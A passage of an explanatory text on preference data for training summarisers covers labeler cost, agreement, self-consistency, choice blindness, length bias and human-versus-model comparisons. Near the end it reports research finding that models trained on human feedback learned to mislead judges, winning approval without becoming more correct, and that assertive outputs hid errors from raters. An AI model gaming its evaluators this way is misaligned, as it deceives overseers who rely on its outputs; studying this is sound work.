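The experiment also can't show that comparisons were the best use of the labelers' time. They could have spent their thousands of hours on the project writing good summaries, known as demonstrations, for a supervised model to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test needed such a model and say it would have been too expensive. Their supervised models learned from summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts, so some of the policy's advantage may come from involving careful people at all.

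Many of the same researchers came closer to a fair test with novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). Hired labelers wrote summaries of short passages and also compared summaries written by models. As the amount of data grew, reinforcement learning on the comparisons improved faster than imitation of the labelers' summaries. Labelers also made comparisons nearly three times as fast as they wrote summaries, so the advantage was clearer per hour of work. This is good evidence that comparisons can be more useful for training than the same amount of writing, although passages from novels differ from Reddit posts.

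Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, returned to the Reddit data. They varied the total number of training examples from 100 to 20,000 and split each total between references and Stiennon's comparisons. They trained models on the references with supervised learning, then on the comparisons with DPO. Across the four tasks they studied, references alone worked best below about 1,000 examples. With larger totals, it was better for most of the examples to be comparisons. For summarisation, a model trained on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them references, did about as well as one trained on 20,000, three quarters of them references.

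They counted a reference and a comparison as equally expensive, which probably understates the case for comparisons if Wu's labelers are typical. But their references were again lines written by Reddit users, so they couldn't test how well the same number of carefully written summaries would have worked.

Cost also affects who should make the comparisons. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared human preference data with synthetic data, which is much cheaper, at equal budgets. Synthetic data brought quick improvements, which then levelled off. Human data caught up on a test of general helpfulness, but only with more than ten times the budget, and it didn't catch up on summarisation within the budgets tested.

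## How far people agree with each other and with themselves

Most of the comparisons behind the 2020 policies were each a single choice by one labeler. If a second labeler would have picked the other summary, or the same labeler would have done so a week later, the reward model learned more about that occasion than about the summaries. How well a choice measures quality therefore depends partly on how often the same labeler, or a different one, would make it again.

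### Agreement among the 2020 judges

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons where two judges choose the same summary. Two judges who guessed at random would agree 50% of the time. The table shows the rates that Stiennon and colleagues reported. They left out comparisons where a judge was indifferent, which probably raises the rates a little.

| Judges | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
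| Labeler and researcher | Summaries by the smaller supervised model | 77% (± 2) |
| Two researchers | Summaries by the smaller supervised model | 73% (± 4) |
| Two labelers | Training data | 72% |
| Two researchers | Easiest pairs | about 80% |
| Two researchers | Hardest pairs | about 65% |
| Two researchers | Pairs they had discussed | about 95% |

The researchers, who set the standard, agreed with one another on 73% of pairs, and the labelers agreed with them on 77%, a gap within the margin of error. A labeler could therefore stand in for a researcher about as well as another researcher could, partly because the researchers had kept the labelers who agreed with them. But the researchers had written the instructions and still differed on about one pair in four, so better labelers alone would not have removed the disagreement.

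The easiest comparisons are between a supervised model's summary and the reference, and the hardest are between two summaries from the same trained policy. As a policy improves, more of the comparisons worth making are hard, and each label then carries less information.

The 95% is harder to interpret. Discussion can bring out a detail that one judge missed, such as the question about paying extra rent in the false summary F, and then much of the original disagreement was error. Discussion can also lead the less confident judge to defer to the other.

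### From agreement rates to majorities

An agreement rate of 72% sounds low, but it is compatible with fairly lopsided opinion. Suppose that on every pair a share *p* of people prefer the same summary. Two people agree if both are in the majority or both are in the minority:

**Agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)²**

If five people in six prefer the same summary in every pair, two people chosen at random will agree 25/36 + 1/36, or about 72%, of the time. The rate is the same if people are unanimous on four pairs in nine and evenly split on the other five, since two people would then agree on all of the four and, on average, half of the five.

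Majority votes help to tell these patterns apart. In the five-in-six case, the majority of three labelers picks the more popular summary 93% of the time and agrees with a fourth person 78% of the time. In the other case, a majority vote doesn't raise agreement, because on an evenly split pair the majority of three is as random as a single vote. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three labelers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, close to the five-in-six prediction. This suggests that on many disputed pairs most people lean the same way, and that a good part of the disagreement comes from individuals who depart from a shared view.

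Collecting three votes per pair costs three times as much as collecting one, and Stiennon and colleagues preferred to cover more pairs. Their attempts to clean the data mostly failed. Labels given with little confidence were less useful than confident ones, but leaving them out made the reward model worse. Leaving out the workers with poorer agreement didn't help either.

More recent figures are similar. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs on average. They agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels, but the limit should be higher. A person is sometimes in the minority, while a model could always pick the more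 popular report. In the five-in-six case, such a model would match a randomly chosen person 83% of the time, compared with 72% for another person. (None of this means that the majority is right, since judges can also agree because they share a mistake.)

### Training on disputed pairs

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether a reward model learns most from the pairs on which everyone agrees, as it should if agreement is a sign of good data. They used the pairs from the 2020 data that more than one person had judged.

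In one example, 22 people chose between two summaries of a post about a woman's relationship with a married man who still lives with his wife. All 22 preferred the summary that says he is separated and the woman's friends don't support her. In another example, both summaries ask whether a road trip should revisit childhood places or go somewhere new, and the vote was 11 to 11.

Gooding and Mansoor trained a reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 pairs: those with the lowest agreement, those with the highest, pairs chosen to cover a range of agreement levels, and a random sample. The model trained on the range predicted people's choices on new pairs best, and the one trained on the lowest agreement clearly did worst. The researchers then compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, and the table shows the rank correlations.

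| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The poor result for disputed pairs is expected because the label on an 11–11 pair is close to random. Gooding and Mansoor attribute the weakness of the unanimous pairs to the two summaries differing so much in quality that a model can tell them apart by superficial features. They suggest generating easy pairs automatically and saving people's time for subtler ones.

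The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. The researchers note that the random sample and the deliberate spread had much the same mix of agreement, yet the two differ by 0.34 on factual consistency. They also tested the finished summarisers with ROUGE, which is a poor measure of whether the summaries had improved. The safest conclusion is that a developer should neither train mainly on disputed pairs nor discard every pair without unanimous agreement.

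### What an even split can mean

Labelers might split evenly between V1 and V2, the two valid summaries of the tenant's post, because the summaries are equally good, because the labelers clicked without reading, or because half wanted the landlord's offer included and half wanted it left out. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a score difference of zero in all three cases.

More data can separate them, as long as someone collects the right kind:

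| Cause of the even split | Same person, asked again | V1 against the false summary F |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good summaries | Often switches | Nearly everyone picks V1 |
| Careless labelers | Often switches | Also close to even |
| Groups with opposite needs | Repeats the choice | Nearly everyone picks V1 |

A single label per pair can't distinguish disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency, and neither can many labels from different people unless the developer records who gave each one.

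In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), annotators overall liked summaries by freelance writers and by the OpenAI model Instruct Davinci equally well. Their agreement on which was better was only 0.07, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Carelessness alone doesn't explain the low agreement, because the same annotators reached 0.32 when they judged which summary was more informative. Individuals differed considerably in which they favoured overall, and the paper attributes the even result to personal taste in style. People don't always prefer summaries written the way they write their own. One annotator, who had also written summaries for the study and rephrased the articles freely, preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time, although the model copied much more from the articles.

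### When one score serves two groups

Suppose a source has two valid summaries, one short and one long. Sixty percent of readers always prefer the short one, and 40% always prefer the long one. The fitted score for the short summary is then higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. A model that maximises this score gives everyone the short summary, so 40% of readers never get the one they prefer.

The data would look the same, with the same score of 0.41, if every reader were torn and chose the short summary 60% of the time. In that case, giving everyone the short one would do little harm.

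The penalty for moving away from the starting model does little to protect the minority's preference. Under the 2020 reward formula, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of writing the short summary instead of the long one by e^(0.41/β). With β at 0.05, that is 1.5 to the 20th power, or about 3,300. If the starting model wrote both equally often, the ideal policy would write them in a 60 to 40 ratio only if β were 1. In practice, training moves the policy towards this ideal without reaching it.

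The score also leaves out how much the choice matters to each reader. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to college in the United States. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while some poorer students miss information they need to afford college. The paper calls information such as the users' income hidden context, because it affects their choices but isn't part of the reward model's input.

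They also prove that, if people compare every pair equally often and there is unlimited data, a reward model's fitted scores rank the candidates by their Borda counts. A candidate's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the share of people who choose it over another candidate, averaged over all the candidates.

This can produce odd results. Add a third candidate to the short and long summaries, a copy of the long one with a typo. The 60% still put the short summary first, the 40% still put it last, and everyone prefers the clean long summary to the misspelled copy. These are the average shares against the other two candidates:

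- The short summary beats each of the others 60% of the time, for an average of 60%.
- The long summary beats the short one 40% of the time and its copy 100% of the time, for an average of 70%.
- The misspelled copy beats the short summary 40% of the time and never beats the original, for an average of 20%.

The long summary now has the highest score. The fitted model predicts that about 58% of people will choose it over the short one, but 40% actually do. The scores changed because the two summaries were compared with a different set of candidates, even though people's opinions of the two stayed the same.

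Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labelers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In this example, the 60% could return the short summary to first place by pretending to prefer the misspelled copy to the clean one.

### Evidence that people differ systematically

These examples assume that groups with different needs exist. If disagreement were only random error, collecting more votes would cure it.

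Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two collections of paired chatbot answers in which several people had judged each pair. Excluding pairs on which people expressed only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about the better answer on 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. The researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each collection, drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement, and then labelled further samples with those causes, allowing more than one per pair.

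Length was the most common cause of disagreement, playing a part in 38% of the disputed pairs in one collection and 44% in the other. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. About a fifth of disputes arose because the request was ambiguous. Errors in an answer played a part in 14% of the disputed pairs in the first collection and 24% in the second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator mistakes.

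That fits what is known about summaries, which vary largely because of length and unstated purpose. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts. They also did not ask the same annotators again. A person who prefers the 53-word answer today might prefer the longer one tomorrow, which would mean they have no settled taste in length.

Their tests of reward models are more conclusive. Models trained in the usual way scored the two answers about as far apart on disputed pairs as on pairs where people agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's vote instead of only the majority's. In theory, the two answers in an evenly disputed pair should get equal scores, but a reward model sees each pair only a few times and has to generalise from others. It appears to learn to score, say, longer answers higher, and to do so as strongly on disputed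 pairs as on the rest.

### Ways to keep the disagreement

One way researchers have tried to avoid averaging such differences away is to state the reader's purpose before people choose between summaries. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, had people rank three language models' summaries of 300 news articles, 100 from each of three collections. The annotators ranked them first by overall preference, then by how well they would suit someone monitoring the news for important world events, and then by how well they captured the main details and left out unnecessary ones.

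On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the model StableLM beat GPT-4 only 21% of the time on overall preference, but 76% of the time on main details. StableLM also beat another model, FlanT5, 54% of the time overall, but lost to it 53% of the time for the reader following world events. A shift that small could be chance. GPT-4 beat FlanT5 for every purpose. Overall preference and capturing the main details were evidently different criteria, and a reward model trained on overall preference would serve some readers badly.

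Stating the purpose makes hidden context visible, but it requires a new set of comparisons for each purpose, and the developer has to know the purposes in advance.

Another approach is to train several reward models. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) did this with the 2020 Reddit comparisons, which record who made each choice. It trained personal reward models for the five labelers with the most comparisons, and also tried grouping labelers. The policy could then give the 60% short summaries and the 40% long ones. But each model has less data to learn from, and the developer has to find out which kind of reader is asking.

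A reward model can also predict a range of scores for each candidate instead of a single number. Zhang and colleagues trained one that gives each answer an average score and a spread, and treats a pair as disputed if the averages are close compared with the spreads. On one collection, their model and an ordinary reward model both predicted individual choices with 66% accuracy. Given one disputed pair and one agreed pair, their model identified the disputed one 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary model, which is slightly worse than guessing.

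So this method loses no accuracy, but it detects disputes only moderately well. A wide spread doesn't show which readers want which version, so it is most useful as a warning, for instance to leave a pair out of training or to have the model ask the reader a question. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the spread to make a chatbot's reward model cautious, by marking down answers whose scores varied widely. A cautious summariser would favour a summary that nearly everyone finds acceptable over one that most people love but some can't use.

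### Asking the same person again

All these remedies assume that each person's preferences are fairly steady. That assumption is worth checking, because in 1961 people picking out important sentences repeated only 55% of their earlier selections.

Lin and Hovy (2002), in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries*, used data from the first DUC evaluation to check whether assessors were consistent with themselves. For each sentence of a summary they had written themselves, assessors had marked whether a program's summary covered all, most, some or hardly any of it. Most of the programs copied sentences from the source, so the same sentence often appeared in several summaries, and an assessor should have given it the same mark each time. For summaries of single articles, 18% of the 5,921 judgements involved the same text getting different marks, and 2.4% involved three different marks. For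 summaries of several articles, 7.6% of judgements involved the same text getting different marks.

Lin and Hovy then recalculated the programs' scores using the highest and the lowest of the conflicting marks. For summaries of several articles, these marks allowed 162 different rankings of the 16 entries, two of which were sets of human summaries. But the entries fell into seven groups that always kept the same order, with the human summaries on top. The assessors' inconsistency therefore made the order of similar programs uncertain but did not hide large differences in quality.

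*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested choices directly, rather than marks for coverage. People compared two chatbot answers to their own questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They repeated their choice in 74% of cases when they had first called the answer much better, and in 59% when they had called it slightly better.

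With so few people and pairs, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Still, 68% is no higher than the agreement between different people in the studies above. By the formula for agreement rates, a person who chose their preferred answer in each pair 80% of the time would agree with themselves 68% of the time. If people judging summaries are as inconsistent, much of the disagreement between them could occur without any lasting difference in what they want, and a personal reward model would partly be fitting passing variation in one person's judgments.

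Stiennon and colleagues checked whether labelers' preferences gradually shifted. Most batches included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and the reference summaries, and labelers chose each at a fairly constant rate. The group's average was therefore stable, but individual labelers could still have wavered in both directions.

### Choices that people did not notice changing

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) raises a stronger doubt. It adapts an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces, received the other photograph by sleight of hand, and explained why they had chosen it. Psychologists call the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

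Wu had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen answer alone and asked why they had chosen it. On four of the 20 pairs, the page instead showed the rejected answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

One participant chose an explanation that traced Lucifer's name "the morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

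It is tempting to conclude that the original choices had no basis, but the experiment doesn't show that. Noticing a swap takes memory of which of two unfamiliar texts one has just picked, with no second text on the screen for comparison. Someone can choose for a good reason and then forget the wording. The written reasons support this reading in part:

| What the participant wrote after a swap | Share |
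|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer they had chosen | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 21% |
| Gave reasons too vague to match either | 35.5% |

In a third of cases, people missed the swap but still described their own choice. Only a fifth clearly defended the answer they had rejected. Language models did the sorting, and Wu notes that a check by people would make it more secure. The two answers in a pair may also have been about equally good, which would give people little reason to protest at seeing the other one. Participants chose the same answer as the dataset's original labelers only 56% of the time.

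The result weakens the common safeguard of asking labelers to explain their choices, because a developer can't assume that a fluent explanation reflects the real reason.

Wu also measured how wrong labels affect training by reversing some of the labels in a large set of chatbot comparisons. Reversing 10% lowered a small reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the errors would be hard to detect with the usual test. Halving the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers required reversing about 16% of the labels for that model and 33% for a larger one. The 91% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because nobody swaps the answers in ordinary labelling. The original labels also contained ordinary human inconsistency, and the models still learned from them.

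### Preferences formed on the spot

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They borrow two ideas from research on surveys and decisions. A non-attitude is an answer given by someone who has no opinion, perhaps to be cooperative. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. It carries some information, but other considerations may come to mind if the question is worded differently or asked on another day.

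Their clearest example of a non-attitude involves a chatbot that replied to "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. The same person rated this exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They illustrate a constructed preference with a neutral reply to the question of whether Kanye West is a good role model. One person rated it 87 and later 54, possibly because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

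In another dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Some pairs of requests had nearly the same meaning in different words, and on 17% of those pairs the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. Less consistent people also tended to give lower harm ratings. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent people, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests.

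So choosing whose labels to keep can change what a model learns, but it is less clear that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates almost every request close to 100 will look consistent because their ratings barely vary, and keeping such people raises average consistency. Removing people at random would also overturn some close votes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting labels this way improves a reward model.

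They also accept that many comparisons, particularly those between answers of clearly different quality, probably rest on stable preferences. Their data are ratings of conversations and harmful requests, not choices between summaries, and people disagree more about values than about whether a summary matches its source. A labeler who reads the tenant's post carefully has a reason to reject F that will still hold next week. But the same labeler may well construct a preference between V1 and V2, picking V1 after imagining a housing adviser and V2 after imagining someone in a hurry.

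Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small number of items to find out how often people contradict themselves. This would fit easily into a project like Stiennon's in 2020, where labelers already received 10% to 20% of their questions from a shared pool so that the researchers could compare them with one another. Showing labelers a few of the same pairs again some weeks later would separate those who waver from those who consistently want something different from the others.

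## What people reward and what they miss

Repeating a few pairs would show whether labelers are consistent, but consistent labelers can still be wrong. If they all skim the source and pick the longer summary, they will agree with one another and with themselves even when the shorter one is better. To find out what their choices measure, researchers have to compare them with something else, such as the features of the winning summaries or a slower check of the facts.

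### Longer summaries

V2 is the valid summary of the tenant's post that leaves out the landlord's offer. Adding "Landlord offers ten percent off" would make it longer and more complete, while adding "Any advice would be really appreciated" would only make it longer. A labeler who cares about coverage should reward only the first addition, but one who judges by length will reward both. So a preference for longer summaries isn't a mistake in itself, and it is hard to tell from overall results which kind of labeler produced it.

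Labelers rated the first three sentences of news articles 0.69 points above the published highlights. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that this gap would shrink to 0.14 points if the sentences were only as long as the highlights. Length, or the content that comes with it, therefore explains about four fifths of the gap.

The reward model had a stronger preference for length than people did. In the test on summaries that someone had edited to improve them, the two picked the improved version about equally often overall. But when the edit made the summary shorter, people chose the improved version 76.4% of the time and the larger reward model only 62.6%. A more detailed breakdown, with slightly different figures, includes the edits that added words:

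| Edit | People chose the improved version | Reward model chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Made the summary longer | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Made the summary shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% |

The reward model identified improved summaries as well as people did when the edit added words, but less well when it removed them. People also chose the shortening edits less often than the lengthening ones, perhaps because they share the bias towards length, or because cutting a few words usually improves a summary less than adding a missing fact. The gap was about 12 points for people and 23 for the reward model. Training a policy on such scores favours longer summaries, and the 2020 policies did write longer summaries than the references.

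### Which features win

In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) looked for other features that help a summary win comparisons. They took 5,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries from the data OpenAI released after the 2020 project. A program measured each summary's length and its overlap with the post. GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions about the other features, such as whether the summary was clear, whether it served the same purpose as the post, and whether the post supported each of its facts.

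They then treated each feature as a player in a league. If a labeler chose a long, clear summary over a short one with several unsupported facts, "long" and "clear" each scored a win over "short" and over "several unsupported facts". Features found in both summaries did not count. They used a Bradley–Terry model to turn the wins into a strength for each feature. The table shows some of the strongest and weakest features.

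| Feature of the summary | Strength |
|---|---|
| Same purpose as the post | 0.074 |
| Clear | 0.059 |
| Same style as the post | 0.050 |
| Fluent | 0.043 |
| No unsupported facts | 0.038 |
| In the longest quarter | 0.034 |
| In the shortest quarter | 0.014 |
| Three or more off-topic facts | 0.010 |
| Three or more unsupported facts | 0.007 |

By the Bradley–Terry formula, a summary in the longest quarter beats one in the shortest quarter about 71% of the time, and a summary with no unsupported facts beats one with three or more about 85% of the time. So labelers did punish summaries that made a lot up. But their instructions put accuracy above purpose and style, and it comes below both in the table. Having a single unsupported fact was not among the most favoured features or the least favoured. That is a worry for cases like F, the false summary of the tenant's post, which makes only one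 mistake.

The table doesn't reliably show what labelers cared about, for two reasons. First, every feature of a winning summary gets credit, even if only one mattered, and good features tend to occur together. For example, fluent summaries also had fewer unsupported facts. Second, GPT-4 made errors. It was right about unsupported facts 89% of the time in a manual check of 50 summaries, and random mislabelling would make factual accuracy look less important than it was.

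Hu and colleagues found that the preference for long summaries was stronger for news articles than for Reddit posts. They suggest that longer news summaries are preferred because they give more detail. The 48-token limit on Reddit summaries may also explain part of the difference, since it left little room for their lengths to vary.

### Confident mistakes

Stiennon and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people can easily notice an inaccurate summary of a news article just by reading the article. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested how well people notice errors. They collected news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of each output from 1 to 5 by their own criteria. A different group checked the same outputs for ten kinds of error.

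Six of the ten kinds of error lowered the overall ratings, and the other four were rare. Refusing a reasonable request lowered them most. Factual errors lowered them much less, as did misstatements of the request, which included the article when the task was to summarize one.

The people checking for errors had trouble distinguishing one kind from another. The researchers sometimes showed them an output that the same model had written for a different request. Such an output is irrelevant, but no more likely than usual to be factually wrong or to contradict itself. The checkers still marked it down for both, which suggests that a poor first impression affected their judgement.

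In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added a hidden instruction telling the model to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers again checked the outputs for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of outputs in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Misstatements, crowd | Misstatements, researchers |
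|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowd found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. The crowd found factual errors at more than half the researchers' rate when the output sounded cautious, but at less than a tenth of their rate when it sounded assertive.

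The sample was small, with 300 outputs spread over five instructions, two of which varied how complex the language was. The factual error rates therefore rest on roughly 6, 12 and 14 errors, so the higher rate in assertive outputs than in cautious ones may be chance. The cautious outputs were also often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be chance. The figures combine all three tasks, and people may do better on summaries alone, where they have the article in front of them.

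Assertive outputs also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Assertiveness may impress people, or people may describe good answers as assertive. Llama 2, which was trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues take this as evidence that such training raises assertiveness more than quality, but call it preliminary because the two models also differ in other ways. If they are right, training on human preferences moves a model towards the style in which people miss the most errors.

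### Human summaries against model summaries

People who are easily impressed by fluent, confident writing should overrate summaries by language models. Liu and colleagues make this argument in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, published in June 2026, and their study is the largest recent comparison of human and model summaries. It covers five kinds of source:

- Chinese web novels
- scientific papers, with news stories about them as the human summaries
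- groups of news articles about the same event
- recordings of conference talks
- European Union laws in 24 languages

For each of 1,820 sources, raters saw one human summary and one each by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, in random order and without labels. Three raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six by overall quality. Of 787 applicants, 167 passed the raters' entry test, which required their scores to correlate with an expert's on all four qualities.

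Human summaries won most of the rankings and led on content, but two of the five models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, beat them on coherence. In follow-up tests on 120 sources, the researchers also changed how they prompted the models. The table shows how often the human summary beat a model's on each quality, averaged over the five models.

| Prompt | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
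|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71% | 68% | 42% | 49% |
| One-sentence instruction | 75% | 74% | 50% | 53% |
| List the main claims first | 66% | 65% | 42% | 54% |
| Draft, then correct | 69% | 64% | 44% | 56% |

Better prompts narrowed the human lead on content but didn't remove it.

The models did better in two earlier studies. In *References Matter*, three master's students in computational linguistics rated summaries of 48 documents from 12 genres. Each document had five human summaries and one each by Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.

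| Summaries | Coherence | Fluency | Consistency with the source | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 4.75 | 4.82 | 4.48 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.74 | 4.61 | 4.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4.66 | 4.68 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3 | 4.71 | 4.78 | 4.14 | 4.09 |
| Human | 4.54 | 4.70 | 4.48 | 4.22 |

The paper concludes that the models typically scored higher than people, but this is mainly true of how the summaries read. The models beat the human average in six of eight cases on coherence and fluency, but in only three of eight, with one tie, on consistency and relevance. Liu and colleagues found a stronger version of this pattern.

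The other study is *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, in which annotators preferred summaries by freelance writers and Instruct Davinci about equally. Length couldn't have influenced this result much, because the researchers adjusted their prompt until the model's summaries were about as long as the writers', averaging 52 and 53 words. Annotators judged the writers' summaries more informative only 51% of the time, even though the writers paraphrased much more, which might have let them fit more facts into the same space.

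### Why the results differ

| Study | Sources | Human summaries | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* | 100 news articles | By freelance writers | Six freelancers | Even |
| *References Matter* | 48 documents in 12 genres | Five per document | Three students | Models slightly ahead on style |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,820 novels, papers, news groups, talks and laws | Published with the source or dataset | 167 screened crowd workers | People clearly ahead |

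Differences between the models can't easily explain these results, because the lead of human summaries was largest in the newest study, which used much stronger models than Instruct Davinci. A bias towards length can't explain that lead either, because the human summaries in that study were shorter than the models'.

The result of comparing a model with people can depend heavily on the quality of the human summaries. In the news study, crowd workers judged 98% of the model's summaries faithful to the article, against 93% of the freelance writers' and 64% of those published with the articles. A researcher who compared the model with the published summaries would have concluded that it was far better than people. Many of the published summaries were not written to stand alone. Some, for example, are bullet points for readers who could already see the article.

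Liu and colleagues also used published summaries, but those did well. They also paid 81 people to write new summaries of 120 of the sources, without AI and with up to two hours for each. With these, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew for every kind of source. For scientific papers, the informativeness lead rose from 0.34 to 0.43 points. The freelance writers in the news study spent about 12 to 15 minutes per article, so effort may explain part of the difference. But their articles were also shorter and simpler, so more time may not have helped much.

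This suggests that the difficulty of the source is a likelier explanation. Liu and colleagues divided the scientific papers into three groups by length and had language models score the summaries. The human lead on informativeness was 0.18 points for the shortest papers and 0.54 for the longest. People and models may do about equally well on a short news article, where the main points are obvious, and differ more when the important content is spread across a long document. The human lead was also large for groups of news articles, where a summariser has to combine several accounts. So the subject may matter less than the amount of material to combine.

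The judges also differed between the studies. Liu and colleagues admitted only raters who scored summaries as experts did, and later excluded anyone whose scores drifted too far from the other raters'. Agreement on each quality was at least 0.70, far higher than for overall preference in the news study. Screening probably made the raters more careful, but it also means the results reflect the experts' idea of a good summary, and ordinary readers might care less about completeness.

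Accuracy scores can also depend on what counts as an error. Raters could use outside references to check claims about general knowledge, so correct background didn't count as an error. Automatic fact checks used only the source, and on these the human summaries of scientific papers scored 0.69, below the models' average of 0.74. The human summaries scored higher than the models on the other four kinds of source. Journalists often explain a scientific finding with facts that aren't in the paper, which is unfaithful in the strict sense, although readers may be glad to have them.

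The order of the tasks may also have helped the human summaries. The raters scored informativeness and faithfulness before they ranked anything, which may be why their overall rankings didn't show the preference for fluent models that Liu and colleagues' argument predicts. Hosking and colleagues found that overall ratings reflected errors more closely when the raters had just checked the outputs for them. So Liu and colleagues' argument may hold for quick overall choices, including many of those used to train models, but not for overall judgements in general.

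Difficult sources and well-prepared judges seem the best explanation for the human lead, but no study has varied either one alone. The result for novels also needs some caution because a novel in this collection could run past 100,000 characters, and crowd workers probably didn't read all of it before scoring six summaries.

### Sources that judges can't check

One solution is to divide a long source into pieces that a person can check, as Wu and colleagues did in their 2021 project on novels. Their model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. Labelers judged one step at a time, so they could give feedback quickly without having read the book. The final summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of books. That figure reflects what models could do in 2021 as well as the limits of the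 method.

A summary can look good at every step and still miss something important. Suppose a character hides a key in chapter 2 and the ending depends on it. A labeler who reads only chapter 2 may reasonably prefer a summary that leaves the key out. Labelers at later steps see only summaries, so they can't tell that the key is missing. Someone who had read the whole novel would notice at once, but the method is meant to avoid needing such a reader.

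Training can make matters worse when judges can't check everything. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with verifiable answers. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for the method Stiennon and colleagues used.) In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short computer program.

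For the questions, the researchers trained two models. One was trained with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other with a reward model built from general comparisons of chatbot answers. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. They chose simple tests because people checking programs mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

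People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the verdicts considerably:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts before training | Wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
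| Questions, general chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

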